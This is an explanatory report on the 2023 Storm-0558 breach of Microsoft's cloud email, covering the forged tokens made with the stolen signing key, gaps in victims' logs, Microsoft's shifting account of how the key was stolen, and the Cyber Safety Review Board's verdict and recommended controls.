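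The agency also had to decide whether to shut down the compromised systems. Leaving them running let it keep studying the intrusion, but risked letting the group back in if the NCSC's countermeasures failed. By the second week Microsoft had disabled the key, and the NCSC turned to finding out what the group had taken.

The NCSC never found out exactly what the group took from British organisations. The Board reports that the number of stolen emails is unknown, whereas the State Department could put its own loss at about 60,000. The NCSC individually briefed the victims in the most sensitive positions and asked them what the group might have found in their mail. Their answers could help it judge the possible damage, but the victims could not tell it which messages the group had opened.

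### A search that found nothing

Smaller organisations had even less information. In late June, Microsoft warned a client of the security company Volexity that someone had compromised the email account of an employee who worked on human rights. Volexity's founder, Steven Adair, examined the user's activity in detail and found nothing, according to Reuters' *Microsoft under fire after hacks of US State and Commerce departments*.

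The client had an E3 licence, one level below E5, which included the premium log. E3 and cheaper plans did not record when someone read individual mailbox items, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and licences. In a statement published by The Stack, Adair concluded that "there was nothing for us to find" and said that E3 was probably the most common licence level.

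Adair was campaigning for Microsoft to provide the log for free, and an incident-response company would benefit from having it. However, CISA and the FBI also knew of no other log that would have revealed the activity. The case also suggests that, without Microsoft's warning, a routine check by Volexity would have found nothing and falsely reassured the client.

### Applications beyond email

The Commerce Department and the British victims at least knew that the group had targeted their mail. The stolen key could also have given the group access to other applications. After identifying the key from archived lists, Wiz used Microsoft's documentation to work out which kinds of application would have accepted it.

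Many applications, including websites with a "Login with Microsoft" button, rely on Microsoft to sign users in. Microsoft publishes separate lists of public keys for different kinds of application. An application was exposed if it used a list that included the stolen key. The harm depended on whether the application checked which issuer the key belonged to.

| Accounts the application accepted | Did it trust the stolen key? |
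|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Yes. Wiz's examples include Outlook, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, and customers' own applications. |
| Personal and organisational accounts | Yes for personal accounts. For organisational accounts, only if the application left out the issuer check. |
| Accounts from any organisation | Only if its developers had wrongly set it to use the shared key list. Wiz found Microsoft's instructions on this unclear. |
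| Accounts from a single organisation | No |

The table applies to version 2.0 of Microsoft's sign-in system. Applications on version 1.0 did not use the stolen key to check tokens, so they were safe from it.

Suppose a conference-booking site accepts both personal and work accounts. An intruder with the stolen key could have signed in as anyone who used a personal account there, even if the site checked every token correctly, because the key was valid for personal accounts. Signing in as a ministry official with a work account would have worked only if the site's developers had left out the issuer check. Microsoft's own mail developers had made that mistake, and Wiz feared that many others had too.

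The site's owner would have found it hard to check afterwards which key had signed a user's token, because most applications didn't log the key identifier. A typical log might show that the user signed in at 10:14 without identifying the key.

Wiz suggested two partial substitutes. Owners of applications meant only for organisations could search their logs for tokens with the tenant ID of Microsoft's consumer tenant, since logs are more likely to include the tenant ID than the key identifier. This search would miss a forged token with the victim's own tenant ID. Application owners who had kept web traffic logs could also search them for 35 network addresses that Microsoft had linked to the group. A match would be a strong reason to investigate, but finding none would not rule out an intruder using a different address.

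Disabling the key did not remove all the risk. An intruder already inside an application might have created new access keys or installed a backdoor, and an application that still used an old copy of the key list would have kept accepting forged tokens. Wiz concluded that millions of applications had potentially been vulnerable, but did not explain how it reached that number. It also concluded that most of them lacked the logs to tell whether anyone had broken in.

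Microsoft replied that the post described "hypothetical attack scenarios" and that it had not observed such attacks, according to CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*. A spokesperson told The Washington Post that many of the post's claims were speculative and lacked evidence.

Wiz sells cloud security products, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the danger was large. But its argument about the key rests on public documents that others could check, and Wiz thanked Microsoft for helping make the post technically accurate. The Board later reached the same conclusion about what the key could do, based partly on a briefing from Microsoft.

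Wiz was mainly describing what the group could have done with the key, and Microsoft what it had seen the group do. Some press coverage blurred this distinction. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Cloud Hack Exposed More Than Exchange, Outlook Emails* opens by saying that the key gave the hackers access to other data, something Wiz had not shown.

Microsoft told the Board it was confident that the intrusion had affected only Exchange Online, based on extensive log analysis and direct tracking of the group. This is good evidence for Microsoft's own services but weaker evidence for applications run by other companies, because the booking site in the example could check a token with a public key it had already downloaded, without sending the token to Microsoft. The site would have kept no record of the key, and Microsoft, which could have recognised the key, might never have received the token. The group's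 apparent interest in selected mailboxes makes widespread use elsewhere unlikely, but an application's owner could not rule out use against their own application without the right logs.

### Four kinds of blind spot

The victims lacked evidence for different reasons, and the reason determined whether anyone could still supply it.

| Kind of blind spot | Example | Could the tenant have avoided it by paying more beforehand? | Could the provider have filled it afterwards? |
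|---|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | The key identifier, in most applications' logs | No. The application's owner had to record it. | No |
| Recorded but not sold to this tenant | MailItemsAccessed events, for tenants without a premium licence | Yes | Not in this case |
| Held only by the provider | Microsoft's internal logs of the group's activity | No | Yes, if it chose to |
| Deleted | Old sign-in records | Sometimes, by paying to keep them longer | No |

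The Commerce Department found that Microsoft collected MailItemsAccessed events only for customers with the premium licence. The label "recorded but not sold" is therefore only loosely accurate for these events, and a tenant that upgraded after an intrusion could not get the records from the time of the intrusion.

Records that only the provider holds still exist, so a tenant can ask for them. The Commerce Department did, and received some of them. Even a national authority with legal powers can find it difficult to get information from a provider. From the autumn of 2023, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) pressed Microsoft for information about the company's security, including its use of double key encryption, which locks data with two keys and leaves one with the customer. The BSI could not tell whether attackers might have read data protected this way.

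Microsoft's answers did not satisfy the BSI, which formally ordered the company under German law to provide the information, according to heise online's *BSI sues Microsoft for release of information on security disaster*. (Despite the headline, the agency's spokesperson described an order, not a lawsuit.) Microsoft then published a white paper on double key encryption, CyberMaterial reports. An explanation of double key encryption could help the BSI judge what an attacker might be able to read, but it would not show what Storm-0558 actually read.

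Deleted logs can hamper an investigation even if they held no trace of the intruder. Office 365 kept sign-in logs for only seven days, according to Directions on Microsoft. An investigator called in at the end of June, without copies of older logs, could not have checked sign-ins from May and so could not have ruled out an ordinary stolen password. Microsoft itself lacked logs showing the theft of the key, and attributed the gap to its own retention policies (Microsoft, 2023).

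### How victims learned that they were victims

The list of victims was another record that only Microsoft held. Microsoft began warning organisations on about 19 June and individuals on about 4 July. In its public notice of 11 July, it said it had contacted every affected organisation through the administrators of its tenant. It added that, as far as its investigations indicated, customers who had heard nothing had not been affected.

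An organisation without the relevant logs had to rely mostly on Microsoft's warnings. But for individuals, hearing nothing was weak evidence of safety, because Microsoft was still sending warnings to people in Britain until 14 July. A person could also receive a warning without recognising it as one.

Microsoft sent warnings by text message, by email to recovery addresses and through pop-ups in its authenticator app. Some people told the FBI they had taken these for spam and ignored them. The FBI had planned to notify the officials with the most sensitive information, but then decided to contact every account owner it had identified, with help from other agencies.

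The government needed the victims' names, but Microsoft faced legal and contractual limits on what it could share about victims who had not consented. The group had broken into the personal accounts of some government employees, and Microsoft could not at first give their names to the agencies they worked for. Microsoft recommended that the government obtain a warrant. On 10 July, Microsoft gave the FBI a list of affected accounts in the United States, and by 25 July the FBI had identified nearly all of their owners. In Britain, the NCSC also went through what the Board calls a difficult and time-consuming process to learn who the victims were.

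These limits delayed help, but there is a case for them. An employer has no general right to know about its employees' private mailboxes. Knake (2025) adds, in *Improving Private Sector Cyber Victim Notification and Support*, that when a provider has customers around the world, the government it asks to help a victim might be the one behind the attack.

Congressman Don Bacon's case shows that a warning can fail even when it reaches the right person. Microsoft emailed him to recommend a new password. Bacon thought the email looked strange and possibly fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly. About a month later, on 14 August, the FBI told him that Chinese hackers had been in his email. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2023), Bacon said the hackers had access from 15 May to 16 June and that this was not due to "user error".

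Bacon had responded as security training recommends, but a new password could not stop forged tokens, and by the FBI's dates the group's access had ended weeks before the email arrived. Microsoft explained the intrusion to him only in a later message. The first email prompted him to secure his account but did not tell him that someone had already read his mail, so he could not yet judge what he had lost.

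Knake, who consulted cloud providers and other specialists, found that providers could easily deliver warnings but struggled to get people to believe them. Surveys suggest that most Americans trust Microsoft, but they doubt that a message really comes from the company. They have good reason to, since criminals often send fake security warnings to steal passwords. Large customers may know a salesperson who can call them, but small businesses that signed up through a website usually do not.

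The Board recommended that phone operating systems display a distinctive alert in serious cases, which it compared to the "amber alerts" American phones show when a child has been abducted. Knake saw merit in the idea but thought it unlikely to go ahead in that form, because phone makers and cloud providers would have to invest heavily in a system for rare events. Microsoft, which would presumably bear some of the cost, funded the study. Knake suggested that companies might be more willing to build the system if it covered every kind of account compromise. That would also mean many more alerts, and Knake said people already overlook warnings partly because they receive so many messages.

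## What Microsoft could not establish, and what it told customers

Microsoft based its warnings to victims on its own investigation. Ten days after the State Department called on 16 June 2023, Microsoft's analysts identified the key used in the intrusion, which made the victims much easier to trace. They have never established how the group got the key, but for six months Microsoft left an explanation online suggesting that they very probably knew.

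### From stolen tokens to a stolen key

Microsoft's incident-response team began a routine investigation and soon recognised Storm-0558 from its servers and methods. The investigators did not know how the group was getting in, and at first assumed it was stealing genuine tokens from customers' devices.

The assumption fitted what Microsoft knew of the group, which had shown an interest in stealing and reusing tokens since at least August 2021, but which Microsoft had never seen forge tokens with a stolen signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google linked Storm-0558 to the hackers behind Operation Aurora, who were known for forging tokens and had targeted Google and dozens of other companies in 2009. Google made that link only after Microsoft disclosed the 2023 breach.

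The assumption failed when the group's credentials in Exchange Online did not match any token in the identity system's logs. The analysts then suspected a stolen organisational key, a natural guess because the tokens opened organisations' mailboxes. On 26 June they found that a consumer key had signed the tokens. Staff worked through the night, and on 27 June Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating, which brings in its most senior leaders.

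This sequence is another reason to doubt the Board's claim that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before anyone understood that the group was using it. The Board cites an unnamed source and Microsoft's July analysis for that date, but the analysis does not contain it. The Board also says in one passage that the group turned to phishing almost immediately after the action of 24 June, and in another that it did so almost immediately after the countermeasures of 27 June. Both passages probably describe the same event, and 27 June is the more likely date.

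The group's behaviour also fits the later date. Microsoft saw the group bring new servers for replaying tokens into use on 28 and 29 June, and the group shut down the last of them on 4 July. It may have continued that long because Microsoft did not block the key's remaining use, on personal accounts, until 3 July. If the later date is right, the group could have read a victim organisation's mail for up to three more days.

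### A marker for finding victims

Before 26 June, Microsoft could find forged tokens only by searching for tokens with no matching record in the identity system's logs. If a large tenant used a million tokens in a month, five of them forged, and the logs had lost one record in a thousand, that search would return the five forgeries and about 1,000 genuine tokens. A search for organisational tokens signed with the 2016 consumer key would return only the five forgeries, because no Microsoft system signs tokens that way.

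Consumer keys normally sign tokens for personal accounts, so the marker worked for those accounts only because Microsoft had stopped signing with this key. If the stolen key had still been in use, forged tokens would have been much harder to trace, because genuine tokens would have had the same identifier.

After Microsoft invalidated the key, the group kept trying to sign requests with it, and those attempts helped Microsoft determine how far the group's access had extended. The group's signing malware also helped Microsoft focus its search. Microsoft told the Board that it believed it had determined the exact number of people the group had targeted.

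That belief is reasonable for the period Microsoft could search. The marker raised hardly any false alarms, but it could miss victims because it worked only on logs Microsoft had kept. It would also have missed any tokens the group had forged with another key.

### Telling CISA

Microsoft was slow to share what it was learning with CISA. According to the Board, Microsoft did not know the cause for some time and was reluctant to share data until it was more certain. CISA eventually approached Microsoft, which then gave the agency detailed briefings on the group's methods and limited access to its forensic work on the group's servers.

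Waiting had some merit, because in the first ten days Microsoft would have passed on a wrong theory, as it did in Britain. But CISA was already gathering data at the State Department and looking for victims elsewhere. Microsoft could have told it what the analysts had seen and labelled the explanation as a guess. The FBI had a better experience than CISA. It told the Board that Microsoft had volunteered technical evidence and had been critical to its understanding of the intrusion.

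### Forty-six hypotheses and no log

After Microsoft identified the key, it had to explain how the key had left a system designed to contain it. Its teams drew up 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography and that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it.

For each of the 46 hypotheses, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. The last two tasks are worthwhile even if the first fails. Closing all 46 routes would also close the one Storm-0558 used, provided it was on the list. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft told the Board that this work was still going on.

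The main obstacle was the age of the evidence. If the key was stolen in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, the theft was about two years old when the investigation began, and Microsoft no longer had logs that could show it. Microsoft found no sign of a break-in at the signing system and no evidence of a malicious insider, but the missing logs weaken both findings. It also scanned its network for copies of the key outside the signing system, which would have been evidence of a leak, but had found none by the end of the Board's review.

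The start of the mail theft is also uncertain, because Microsoft's date of 15 May 2023 is based on logs kept for 30 days. Microsoft's list of servers the group used during the campaign includes a proxy first seen on 9 March, and Microsoft writes that the group "shifted" to dedicated servers for replaying tokens as early as 15 May. These details give some support to an earlier start. The group was evidently active before 15 May, but the proxies could have carried phishing or other activity, so they do not prove that it was already forging tokens.

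The period of possible access is much longer for personal accounts. The key was valid for those accounts all along, so a group that stole it in 2021 could have read Outlook.com mail for two years before anyone investigated. No published evidence suggests that this happened, but Microsoft could not rule it out with only 30 days of logs.

The group may also have taken other keys. In its first notice, Microsoft said it had no indication that the group had used any. But a key that the group had copied and not yet used would have left no forged tokens to find. The Board considered the question unresolved, and CISA, after reviewing Microsoft's public statements, wanted more clarity about whether intruders could have reached internal servers or further keys. Microsoft revoked every consumer key that had been valid at the time and replaced organisational keys too. This made any stolen copies useless,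 but it did not establish whether the group had already used one.

### The engineer from Affirmed Networks

Microsoft's best lead was an earlier break-in by the same group. In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G and advanced networking company. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an Affirmed engineer because of the engineer's expertise in those fields. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which allowed the compromised device onto its network. The group captured a token and replayed it to pose as the engineer.

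This intrusion lasted from April to August 2021. The group opened documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Microsoft concluded that the group was looking for information about identity systems and the management of Azure, the company's cloud platform.

Microsoft thinks this break-in probably led to the theft of the key, but it acknowledged to the Board that it had no direct evidence connecting the two incidents. Its main reason is that it knows of no other time that Storm-0558 got into its network. That is weak evidence, because the group is skilled and many of the old logs are gone. The group's interest in identity systems makes the connection more plausible, but documents about those systems are very different from a signing key, which Microsoft kept in a separate, restricted environment.

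To connect them, Microsoft needed to explain how the key could have moved from that restricted environment to somewhere the engineer's account could reach.

### The crash-dump account

Microsoft's first messages to customers did not explain how it had lost the key. On 11 July 2023, Microsoft announced in *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity* (2023) that it had completed its countermeasures for all customers, and said that accountability started with the company. Three days later, it published an analysis saying that it was still investigating the loss, but also that it had "identified the root cause". Both statements can be true only if the root cause meant the forged tokens and the faulty check, and excluded the theft of the key that made the forgery possible.

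On 6 September Microsoft published an explanation of how the attackers could have obtained the signing key. When a program crashes, the computer can save a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, for engineers to study. The memory of a signing program may contain its key, so Microsoft's software was supposed to remove sensitive information from the dumps. Microsoft wrote that this had failed because of a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which operations finish, and that the dump had then gone to a debugging environment on a corporate network connected to the internet.

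By this account, the crash happened in April 2021, a month after Microsoft had planned to retire the key. The table compares the account with the correction Microsoft added to the same page six months later.

| Subject | 6 September 2023 | 12 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The dump | The consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a dump with the key in it. | Microsoft has not found a dump containing the key. |
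| The race condition | It let the key into the dump. | It did not affect whether the key could be in the dump, only whether the dump could leave the signing environment. |
| The move | Microsoft moved the dump to the debugging environment, in line with its standard process. | The rules of the time did not prohibit such a move, so it could have happened. They prohibit it now. |
| The scan for stray keys | It missed the key. Microsoft has corrected the problem. | The scanning technology has limitations, which Microsoft will address as it discovers them. |
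| The theft | The group took over an engineer's account with access to the dump. No log shows the theft, but this was the most probable route. | The leading hypothesis is still that the key left through operational errors and that the group reached it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account. |
| The investigation | Concluded | Ongoing |

The correction about the dump undermines most of the original account. If nobody has found a dump with the key in it, there is no evidence that the race condition, the move or the failed scan contributed to the theft. The Board found that Microsoft had only theorised that such a leak was technically feasible.

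In September, Microsoft had admitted doubt only about the last step, the theft of the key from the debugging environment. It presented the crash, the key's presence in the dump and the dump's transfer to that environment as findings, and reporters understood them that way. TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reported that Microsoft had confirmed the key was stolen from its network, and Computer Weekly described the crash as an established event.

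The correction is also hard to interpret. According to the Board, Microsoft had come to think the crash-dump theory was no more probable than others, yet in the correction Microsoft still gives a leading hypothesis that closely resembles it. Both can be true if the key could have left the signing environment in something other than a crash dump. Microsoft does not say what that might have been, and a reader could easily conclude that it still believes the crash-dump theory.

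Microsoft left the original text unchanged beneath the correction. The list of improvements in that text still includes a fix for a race condition that let the key into crash dumps, although according to the correction the race condition did not have that effect. The last entry in the revision history of the company's first notice, dated 6 September 2023, links to the findings. In August 2024 Microsoft added the group's new name to its July 2023 analysis but kept a note saying it had completed its investigation of the key theft.

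### Six months without a correction

Microsoft realised soon after publishing the September post that parts of it were wrong. It told the Board so in November 2023 and said it was still considering whether to update the post. Early in the review, it also told the Board it believed the errors were "not material".

When the Board asked again in writing, Microsoft answered that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. Microsoft also said it would decide whether to update the post once the investigation was complete, although it had already told customers in that post that the investigation was over. On 5 March 2024 it promised the Board an update in the near future. It published the correction on 12 March, 188 days after the original post and eight days before the date on the Board's report.

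Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had to explain the delay to Congress in June 2024. According to TechTarget's *Congress grills Microsoft president over security failures*, Smith said this part of the Board's report had surprised him most. His team had told him that the hypothesis about the cause had changed, but without giving anyone "useful or actionable information". Congressman Clay Higgins did not accept the answer, and Smith replied that he had said the same thing inside the company. In the official transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025), Smith opens his testimony by accepting responsibility for every finding in the Board's report.

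### Why the cause matters to a tenant

Smith's team was right in the narrow sense that no tenant could have repaired Microsoft's signing system, whatever the cause of the leak. Microsoft also said the correction did not change its guidance to customers. But the cause matters a great deal when tenants decide how much to entrust to a provider.

Suppose that in October 2023 a foreign ministry is deciding whether its negotiators may discuss a treaty by email in Exchange Online. The ministry's security officer reads the September post, in which Microsoft blames the leak on three faults and says it has corrected each one: the race condition, the failure to notice the key in the dump, and the failure of the later scan. She reasonably concludes that nobody could steal a key the same way again. If Microsoft had said that it did not know how the key got out, she would have had to consider that someone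 might still be able to steal one the same way. She might then have kept the negotiators' mail elsewhere until Microsoft offered better evidence.

The Board rejected Microsoft's view of the errors for much the same reason. It considered losing a key far more serious when the means are unknown, because the company cannot tell how the intruders got in or whether it has shut them out. Customers had relied on Microsoft's posts and lacked facts they needed to assess their own risk. They could not have found the mistake themselves, because Microsoft held the evidence about the theft.

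A provider can make a second theft less likely without knowing how the first one happened. In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved its signing keys into more secure storage, including hardware security modules, devices designed to sign data without releasing the key. A key stored in one is much less likely to end up in a crash dump or a stray file, so the change protects against many possible routes to theft. But customers have to take Microsoft's word for the improvement, as they did for its crash dump explanation.

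Microsoft's later statements remain tentative about how the key was stolen. In September 2024, TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* described the investigation as ongoing. Microsoft wrote in *Securing our future* (April 2025) that its improvements help against the methods "that we suspect the actor used". The company has not updated its account of the theft since March 2024, and as of December 2026 no public finding explains how Storm-0558 obtained the key.

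## The Review Board's verdict and how well it holds

The Cyber Safety Review Board reached its verdict in March 2024 without knowing how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". The two findings need separate evidence, because a company that takes security seriously can still miss one check and suffer a preventable breach. The evidence that Microsoft could have prevented this breach is much stronger than the evidence about its culture.

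### The seven grounds

The Board gave seven grounds, some of which have little to do with the 2023 breach.

| Ground | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed. | This breach |
| It did not notice the loss of its signing key and heard of the intrusion from a customer. | This breach |
| Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. | This breach, compared with practice elsewhere |
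| In 2021 it let an engineer from a company it had bought connect a compromised laptop to its network. | An earlier break-in with no proven link to the key |
| It took six months to correct its mistaken account of the key theft. | Microsoft's conduct after this breach |
| Another state's hackers got into its corporate email, as it disclosed in January 2024. | A different breach |
| So many essential services depend on its products that it must meet the highest standards. | Microsoft's standing in general |

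Only the avoidable errors, the failure to notice the theft and the comparison with other providers bear on whether Microsoft could have prevented the breach. Microsoft's importance is a reason to judge the company more strictly, not evidence of a poor culture. This stricter standard may partly explain why the verdict was so severe, since the Board conceded that any one of the failings might be understandable by itself.

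The hackers in the 2024 disclosure were a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. They had read email in highly sensitive corporate accounts. In March 2024 Microsoft said they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Board took this as a sign that Microsoft had still not given security the necessary priority. But the Board's review did not cover this intrusion, so it did not establish the causes. The intrusion shows that Microsoft was still vulnerable months after the Storm-0558 breach, but the hackers may have exploited different weaknesses.

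### Which controls would have stopped the forgery?

The Board recommended eight technical mechanisms and said each would have helped prevent, limit or detect the breach. One of them, showing customers which tokens came from the same sign-in, would mainly have helped investigators. The table applies the other seven to the forged token for the imaginary ministry official's mailbox.

| Control | Effect on the forgery | What the effect depends on |
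|---|---|---|
| Automatic key rotation | Prevented with this key | The group not stealing a newer key |
| A database of issued tokens | Prevented | The mail service checking it before opening the mailbox |
| Keys limited to one customer | Limited | Services enforcing the limit |
| Tokens bound to a session | Little or none | |
| A common validation library | Limited to personal accounts | The library including the issuer check |
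| Isolated key storage | Possibly prevented | How the key got out, which nobody knows |
| Hidden marks in genuine tokens | Revealed | The group not copying the mark |

The database is the most dependable of these controls because it works regardless of how the thief obtained the key. The mail service would have looked up each token in the identity system's records and found no entry for the forged ones, as Microsoft's analysts eventually did by hand. The lookup would have been needed when the group first presented its forgery to Outlook on the web, because Microsoft's own software then issued the group a token for Exchange. The Board acknowledges that this approach cannot protect other companies' applications that use a provider's sign-in system.

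Rotation would have retired the 2016 key, but whether it would have kept the group out depends on when the group stole the key. If the theft was in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, monthly rotation would have cancelled the key before the flaw was introduced into the mail systems in 2022. If it was in April 2023, from somewhere that also held current keys, the group could have taken a current key and used it for up to a month. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, so it would have needed to steal at least one more key to keep access that long.

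Microsoft meant the 2016 key only for personal accounts, but the mail service did not enforce that limit. Limiting each key to one customer would not have helped while the service accepted any key on a shared list. It would have worked if the service had fetched only the ministry's own keys, since the stolen key would not have been among them. Someone who stole the ministry's key could then have read only the ministry's mail.

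A common validation library would have protected organisations' mail only if it compared the signing key with the token's issuer. Microsoft's libraries omitted that check, and a single library with the same omission would have spread the flaw to every service that used it. The Board was also concerned with repairs, which were more complicated and urgent because Microsoft used several libraries across its systems.

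Binding tokens to a session would have helped least against forgery. Microsoft used bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A service that uses bound tokens also requires proof that the sender is the rightful holder, such as a signature from a key stored on the user's device. This stops a thief who copies a token, but a forger can supply the proof by naming their own device key in the token.

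The Board's better argument for bound tokens is that investigators, including Britain's, lost time on the theory that the group was stealing tokens from devices. Binding might also have stopped the group in 2021, when it captured and replayed the Affirmed engineer's token.

Isolated storage is harder to assess without knowing how the attackers obtained the key. A hardware security module guards against stray copies of a key, but might not have stopped an insider with permission to request signatures. The Board accepted that such modules may be impractical at some scales, but thought providers could keep keys in isolated systems that release them as rarely as possible.

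Some providers add proprietary data to their tokens and treat any token without it as a warning. The Board compared this to a canary in a coal mine but conceded that an attacker might notice the data and reproduce it. If Microsoft had marked its tokens this way, Storm-0558 might have copied a simple mark, since it had worked in test tenants where it could presumably examine genuine tokens. If it had not copied the mark, Microsoft could have discovered the forgery weeks before the State Department contacted it.

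The Board's verdict that the breach was preventable holds for organisations' mail however the key was stolen, because the issuer check alone would have made the 2016 key useless against it. Published guidance had required that check since 2020. Personal accounts are a harder case because the key was valid for them by design. To protect those accounts, Microsoft needed to keep the key from leaking, retire it in time or recognise tokens it had not issued.

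### What Google, Amazon and Oracle did differently

The Board's stronger phrase, "should never have occurred", implies that Microsoft should have had better controls in 2023. The Board supported this with its finding that competing providers had redesigned their identity systems in response to Operation Aurora.

According to the Board, Google rebuilt its identity system to check tokens, wherever it could, against a database of those it had issued. Google gives each credential a unique identifier when issuing it and later uses the database entry to confirm that the credential is genuine. Google shortened the validity period of tokens that still worked without a lookup. It also automated key rotation where possible, which left a thief less time to find a working key.

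Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives each customer separate keys for each user or role. The customer's software derives a narrower signing key from one of these and signs each request with it, without sending the original key to Amazon. Each signature authorises one specific action, so an eavesdropper who copied a request could at most repeat that action, and Amazon designed the system so that repeating it is safe. Oracle gives every tenant its own pair of keys and requires a signature on each request. The requests travel over an encrypted connection.

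A single stolen key of the kind Storm-0558 used would not open every customer's data in either system. However, Amazon's and Oracle's designs are not direct substitutes for Microsoft's. They authenticate individual requests, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid place outside the scope of their guidance on tokens. This approach probably suits programs that manage servers and storage better than it suits an official reading mail in a browser. Google's system is the closer comparison because Google also runs email for individuals and organisations.

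The comparison shows that the recommended controls were technically feasible, because each was in use at one or more major providers. The Board did not say that any provider used them all. It based its descriptions on meetings with Google, Amazon and Oracle, which compete with Microsoft, and it reports no tests of their systems. The Board recommended that CISA check every year which of these practices the major providers follow, and publish the results. Those results would be much better evidence than the companies' own descriptions.

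### Was the culture to blame?

Microsoft's decision in 2021 to stop rotating consumer keys is the best evidence for the Board's criticism of its culture. A pause was understandable after the outage that year, but it lasted until the breach, and Microsoft added no other safeguard against old keys in the meantime.

Key theft was also a known danger. Besides Operation Aurora, the Board pointed to a 2011 attack on the security company RSA, in which intruders stole the secrets behind the SecurID login codes used by tens of millions of people. Researchers have since linked both attacks to Storm-0558, but even without knowing of that link, Microsoft could have seen that sophisticated attackers wanted such secrets.

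The six-month delay in correcting the crash-dump account supports a separate criticism, of Microsoft's candour with its customers. The compromised laptop is weaker evidence. Microsoft told the Board that it checked some acquired companies for intruders, depending on the risk and the terms of the deal. A skilled espionage group might have gone undetected in a reasonable check, and the Board concluded only that the case "raises questions" about those checks.

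A former employee offered further evidence in an article published the day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, appeared before Congress in June 2024. The former employee claimed that Microsoft had ignored warnings about weaknesses in Active Directory before the SolarWinds compromise, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's Brad Smith acknowledges past security failures, outlines new initiatives* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *TRANSCRIPT* records Smith complaining about the article's timing and saying he had not yet read it. If the claim is true, Microsoft had put off a serious identity problem before, but this is one person's account of a separate incident.

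Hindsight probably makes the pattern look clearer than it was. The errors behind the breach date from 2018, 2021 and 2022. An engineer who postponed retiring a consumer key in 2021 could not have known that the mail systems would start accepting it a year later. The Board also examined Microsoft closely because Microsoft had suffered the breach. Its competitors may have had flaws they were late to fix but no attacker had exploited, and their briefings to the Board were unlikely to reveal them.

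Government standards had not been especially demanding either. As Galluzzo and Regenscheid explain, NIST added specific controls for identity providers, signing keys and token checks to its main security catalogue in November 2023, months after the breach. The Board found that federal rules did not consistently require sound key management. A provider could therefore have met the official rules and still had serious weaknesses in its identity system.

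Still, the case does not rest on hindsight alone, because Microsoft had recognised the problems before the group exploited them and failed to finish fixing them. It had set a retirement date for the key, had planned automatic rotation and had written instructions for the issuer check. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems* reports that NIST also blamed recent token attacks on a combination of weak key protection, excessive trust and poor validation. NIST's view is not fully independent of the Board's, because NIST worked with CISA and the NSA, and both agencies had officials on the Board.

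The evidence supports the Board's criticism well for Microsoft's identity systems, but extending it to the whole company requires a larger inference. The Board does not identify who decided to stop rotating the signing keys or describe the alternatives they considered, so a reader cannot tell whether senior executives accepted the risk or a single team did so without telling them. Either would be a management failure, but they would require different remedies.

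### The Board's sources and members

The Board had no power to compel testimony or documents. CISA describes it as an advisory body, and its recommendations were not binding. The Board thanked Microsoft for "full cooperation", yet the company cited legal privilege in declining to describe its deliberations over the mistaken blog post. A body with subpoena power could have contested that refusal and sought internal messages about the decision to stop rotating keys.

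Readers cannot check all of the Board's sources. More than 40 of the report's 179 footnotes contain only the word "Anonymized". These footnotes support some important details, including the disputed date on which Microsoft disabled the key and the claim that few other victims had premium logs. The central technical findings are better supported. The Board cites its meeting with Microsoft for the halt to key rotation, the absence of an alert and the inadequate libraries, and the company had little reason to invent facts that made it look worse.

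Eight federal officials and four private-sector members took part in the review. None worked for a major cloud provider. Potomac Officers Club's *DHS, CISA Name New Cyber Safety Review Board Members* names Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks among the members who left in May 2024, but neither is on the Board's list of participants. They may have recused themselves, which seems more likely for Whitmore because her employer sells security products. The Board gives no reason for their absence and mentions no recusals.

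The federal members had interests of their own. CISA, the FBI and the NSA each helped respond to the breach, gave evidence to the Board and had an official on it. The Board recommended changes to FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use. But it hardly examined why so many agencies had come to depend on one company for email, a question its own members' departments would have had to answer.

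### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft did not contest the verdict. In his written testimony to Congress, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), its president apologised and acknowledged that stronger steps would have prevented both the Chinese and the Russian intrusions. This admission went further than the Board's verdict, because the Board had not investigated the Russian intrusion. Microsoft knew its own systems and gained little by conceding that point, although a company facing an angry committee has reasons to sound contrite. Smith also deflected some of the criticism during the hearing, according to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024).

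By Smith's count, 16 of the Board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft, and the company was acting on all of them through its Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft had started this programme in November 2023 and expanded it after the Russian intrusion and again after the Board's report. It had hired 1,600 more security engineers that financial year and planned to add another 800 posts. It also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to "Do security" if it conflicted with another priority.

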